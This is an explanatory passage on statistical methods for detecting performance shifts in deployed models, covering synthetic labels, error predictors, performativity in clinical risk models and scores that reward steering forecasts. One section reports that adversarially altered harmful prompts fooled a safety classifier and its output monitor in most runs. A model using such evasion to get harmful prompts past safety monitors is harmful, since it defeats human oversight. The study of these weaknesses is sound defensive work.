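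The full method multiplies the synthetic scores in both steps by a weight η. The expected total is ηA + (R − ηA), which is still R, so the weight affects only the noise. It has to be set before the current data arrive, and Zhang and colleagues estimate the best value from the previous 60 time steps. Suppose the true and synthetic scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, and there are 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is that of the labels-only average times 1 − ρ²/(1 + 1/15). If the correlation is 0.8, this factor is 0.4, so 100 labels give an estimate as precise as 250 labels would alone. If the correlation is 0.5, they match about 130.

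Zhang and colleagues put this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's running-risk monitor. The limit on false alarms still holds, however poor the guesses are. In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 25 percent. One experiment added increasing noise to the photographs given to an image classifier. In another, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200.

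| Experiment | Alarm with synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Images, misclassification rate, labels from a larger model | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Images, Brier score, labels from the deployed model itself | Step 760 | Step 790 |
| Language model, labels from another language model | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600 in the first experiment and at step 280 in the last, so the synthetic labels shortened the delay by 20 and 12 percent, respectively. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm in the first experiment.

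These gains are modest, partly because adding and subtracting scores lets a single estimate range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, and the monitor's margin of error grows with that range. Better guesses led to earlier alarms for the language model, at step 509 on average when a model with 3 billion parameters supplied the labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The same unbiased estimate can also replace the plain average score in any predictable window, where scores from before the change wouldn't dilute it.

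### No labels

A calibrated model's forecasts are enough to estimate its expected score. If the event occurs in a fraction r of the cases with forecast p, the expected Brier score for those cases is p² + (1 − 2p)r. When the model is calibrated, r equals p and the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which requires no outcomes. For the hospital's intensive care model, this gives 0.09 on quiet mornings and 0.25 on busy ones, or 0.17 on average. In the busier season the average is 0.21, which is also correct.

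When r differs from p, the estimate is too low by (1 − 2p)(r − p). In the hospital's concept shift, where the true probability becomes 0.3 every morning, the estimate stays at 0.17 while the expected score rises to 0.25. For the crude model that always forecasts 0.2, the estimate stays at 0.16 while the expected score rises to 0.40. The method assumes that the model is calibrated, which is usually in doubt after a change.

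Monitoring the forecasts for changes can similarly miss new errors. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, applied an online changepoint method to a classifier's confidence in its chosen class. They trained classifiers on nine of the ten handwritten digits and later introduced the tenth, which the classifiers were bound to misclassify. This method can detect the new digit only if the distribution of confidence changes, so it would miss the digit if a classifier misread it as confidently as it read the old ones.

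Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors. They argue that this can be easier than predicting the outcomes, because the second model only has to recognize the groups of cases that the first one handles badly. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to train the error predictor.
2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold for a "large" true error and a threshold for the predicted error. The pair should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below a limit, such as 20 percent.
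3. After deployment, track the share of cases whose predicted error is above its threshold.
4. Subtract the original share of wrong flags and a margin for sampling error. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds an upper bound on the original rate of large errors, plus a tolerance.

The limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about wrong flags, which are cases with a high predicted error but a low true one. Their share of all cases, averaged since deployment, must be no larger than it was before deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests, but an operator without labels can't check for them. The assumption can fail even if the proportion of flags that are wrong stays the same. For example, if one flag in five is wrong and the share of cases flagged doubles from 10 to 20 percent, wrong flags rise from 2 to 4 percent of all cases.

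The monitor also can't detect a pure concept shift, because the error predictor depends only on the inputs.

The next table compares the method with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error. The first experiment created shifts in four datasets by withholding some kinds of cases from training and bringing them back later. The second trained a model on each state's 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years.

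| Data | Monitor | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created shifts | Share of large errors | 83% | 11% |
| Created shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census | Share of large errors | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

In the first experiment, a shift counted as harmful if the same monitor would have raised an alarm with true labels, so the two monitors had different sets of shifts to find. In the census test, which is closer to real use, the better monitor's alarms were rarely wrong, but it missed about half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

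### Monitoring inputs and outputs

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a prompt sent to a language model is harmful. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that labels for these classifiers rarely arrive in real time, so a loss of accuracy may go unnoticed for days or weeks. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 output probabilities with the same number from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the distribution functions of the two samples exceeds a limit set using 50 stable streams.

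Leong tested four classifiers on five kinds of shift in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or jailbreak prompts from public collections. In 86.8 percent of runs, the alarm came after the switch and there was no alarm on a matching stable stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

Most of the new prompts were harmful, so a classifier that works well should give them higher probabilities, which trigger the alarm. Leong therefore describes the result as detection of a change in the outputs, not of lost accuracy. A smaller test used 22 harmful prompts altered to make one of the classifiers rate them as safe. Although that classifier was failing, its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the outputs resembled those for harmless prompts.

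The monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic used to set its limit. It rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing.

Comparing one number per case is simple, but a text or an image can change in ways that this number doesn't reflect. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to measure as the data arrive. At each step it estimates when a change may have happened and trains a classifier to tell later cases from earlier ones. It applies this classifier to the next case and subtracts the classifier's average output on a fixed set of cases from before the change. If the difference is d, the evidence follows the recursion

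Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)(1 + λd),

where λ is the size of the bet. This is the sum form of the e-detector with an estimated baseline. Because of the estimate, the guarantee on the average run length holds only in the limit as the fixed set grows, although 30 cases were enough in the simulations. The classifier must not learn from the fixed set, or the comparison would no longer be fair.

One version of the monitor works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or an image. Another uses yes-or-no questions about the data, which a language model generates. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. The question-based monitor soon began using a question about ambiance, and it raised its alarm almost as quickly as a monitor designed with advance knowledge of what would change.

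Zhou and colleagues also monitored an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, in a rheumatology department, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors with a fixed measure. The alarm was correct, but the change was largely an improvement. The questions showed that doctors less often needed to restructure the drafts or remove irrelevant content after the update, and many of the rheumatologists also reported better notes.

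### Shifts that matter for a decision

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that recent label-free detectors raise an alarm but include no procedure for assessing or responding to it. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) addresses part of this problem by testing whether a change in the data has made an existing decision materially worse than the best alternative. It defines the optimality gap as the expected cost of the current decision minus the lowest expected cost any decision could achieve on the current data.

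The gap corresponds to the divergence term of a proper score. If the decision is a constant forecast p and the loss is the Brier score, the best forecast is the true probability q and the gap is (p − q)². The running risk also includes the entropy term.

The RADAR test first infers the decision maker's priorities from the original decision, assuming it was the best one at the time. It then uses half of the new data to find the best decision now, and the other half to compare its loss with that of the current decision. Splitting the data this way avoids selection bias.

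In one experiment, each product image represented one unit of demand, and the decision was how to divide shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories. A harmless shift replaced some types of clothing with others without changing the three groups' shares. A harmful shift changed the best division of space but hardly affected the cost of the current one. The table shows how often each test rejected its null hypothesis in 50 runs when the shifts were large.

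| Test | Harmless shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |
| Change in the average input | 100% | 14% |
| Any change in the input distribution | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the current decision | 6% | 4% |

Zheng and colleagues also applied RADAR to the Atlanta police department's plan dividing 78 patrol beats into six zones, in force from December 2011 to March 2019. RADAR first rejected the plan in June 2016, while an ordinary changepoint statistic was above its limit at every check. The replacement plan reduced workload imbalance by 43 percent. This suggests the old plan had become inadequate, but nobody knows when, so we can't tell from this case whether RADAR rejected it early or late.

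The test infers the priorities, but the rest of the cost function must be known. If the original decision is consistent with several sets of priorities, the result may be indeterminate no matter how much new data arrives. For a forecasting model, calculating the cost also requires outcomes, so RADAR still needs labels.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 0.8 risk of a complication under standard care. Doctors respond by giving three quarters of them a preventive treatment that lowers the risk to 0.2. The complication then occurs in 35 percent of the group, so the forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.43 instead of 0.16, and the model looks badly overconfident. If the hospital retrained the model on these outcomes, it would learn to give such patients a risk of 0.35, and doctors might stop treating them.

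Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, study this problem. "Performativity" is the effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts. The simplest remedy is to score only untreated patients, whose outcomes the extra treatment hasn't altered, but the model's average score on them can still mislead. Suppose half of all patients have a risk of 0.1 and half a risk of 0.5, and the model forecasts both correctly. With no extra treatment, its expected Brier score is 0.17. If doctors trust the model and treat 80 percent of the higher-risk patients, five sixths of the untreated patients are low-risk, and the score improves to 0.117 although the model hasn't changed. Any fault in its high forecasts also affects fewer of the scored patients.

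One correction weights each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability of remaining untreated. This requires knowing those probabilities, which change as doctors' trust in the model changes. It also gives a few patients very large weights when doctors nearly always follow the model. In a simulation with high trust, a CUSUM of Brier scores with these weights never detected the fault, even though it used the true probabilities.

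Feng and colleagues instead monitor how often the complication occurs at each forecast value. A change in the mix of forecasts then does no harm by itself. They prove that a monitor can use untreated patients alone under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same forecast, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened under standard care. The comparison can also take other recorded facts about the patients into account.
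- The choice is related to the outcome, but at each forecast value the gap in risk between untreated patients and all patients stays constant over time. The estimated risks are then wrong by a fixed amount, but changes in them remain visible.

The first condition fails if doctors notice that a patient looks ill in a way the record doesn't show. The second can still hold, but only if the doctors' judgement affects the gap equally before and after the change.

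Their monitor is a "score-based CUSUM", where "score" means the Fisher score, a gradient of the log-likelihood, and not a penalty for a forecast. It works like this:

1. Use an initial group of untreated patients, whom the operator assumes to come from a stable period, to estimate how the risk depends on the forecast.
2. For each later untreated patient, calculate the gradient with respect to a possible shift in that relation. The estimated risk in this calculation uses only earlier patients.
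3. Add up the gradients from every possible changepoint to the present, and take the largest total in absolute size.
4. Simulate outcomes with no change for the patients actually observed, and raise an alarm when the total exceeds the limit that these simulations give.

The simulations use the forecasts of the patients who went untreated, so the limit adapts as doctors treat more or fewer people. In the main simulations, detection still took longer when doctors trusted the model more, because fewer high-risk patients remained untreated.

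Feng and colleagues tried the method on records of 2,434 patients from a San Francisco hospital, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019, used the next 200 patients as the stable group, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. With a false-alarm limit of 20 percent, the method raised an alarm in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

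They list several possible causes: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. The alarm can't distinguish between them. The change in drug practice also casts doubt on the first condition, which the method assumed here. If doctors began choosing different patients for treatment among those with the same forecast, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the risk under standard care hadn't changed.

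In a second run, which began in October 2020, the hospital's model was retrained continually and the monitor detected no loss of calibration. The chance rose from 54 to 59 percent that the model would rank a patient who became ill above one who didn't. Even 59 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the absence of a calibration alarm doesn't show that a model is useful.

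### Scores that reward steering

Some forecasts can't be correct because people's responses to them make them wrong. A forecast of many infections, for example, may lead a government to impose distancing that prevents them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends forecasting the probability of the outcome separately for each action, such as with and without distancing. Each of these probabilities has a correct value if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else links the forecast to the outcome.

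Even then, a proper score can reward a false forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, restated here in medical terms. A patient's chance of recovery is 0.5 with treatment A and 0.25 with treatment B, and the doctor chooses the treatment with the higher forecast. An accurate model leads to treatment A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A model that understates A's chance as 0.2 leads to treatment B, for which its forecast of 0.25 is correct, and has an expected score of 0.1875. The false forecast halves the patient's chance of recovery but improves the score. The recorded outcomes can't reveal the error, because nobody receives treatment A.

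The false forecast gets a better score because it steers the doctor towards an outcome with less entropy. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores, including the Brier and log scores, can't prevent this in general without limits on how forecasts affect actions. An operator who compares two models by the Brier scores from their own deployments could therefore choose the one that leads to worse care.

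One of their remedies is to score an estimate of the divergence term alone. Suppose n patients received the same treatment after the same forecast f, and a share p̂ of them recovered. The estimate is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where the second part removes the squared error that chance alone would produce. If 7 of 20 patients recover after a forecast of 0.25, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002, which gives no sign of an error. The estimate is unbiased for any n of at least 2, but the patients must share the same true probability, so a group shouldn't span a changepoint.

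In the treatment example, the honest model and the steering model both have an expected divergence of zero, so steering no longer improves the expected score. It isn't penalized either, because the false forecast for treatment A remains untested. That forecast can be shown to be false only if some patients receive each treatment regardless of what the model forecasts, as in a randomized trial.
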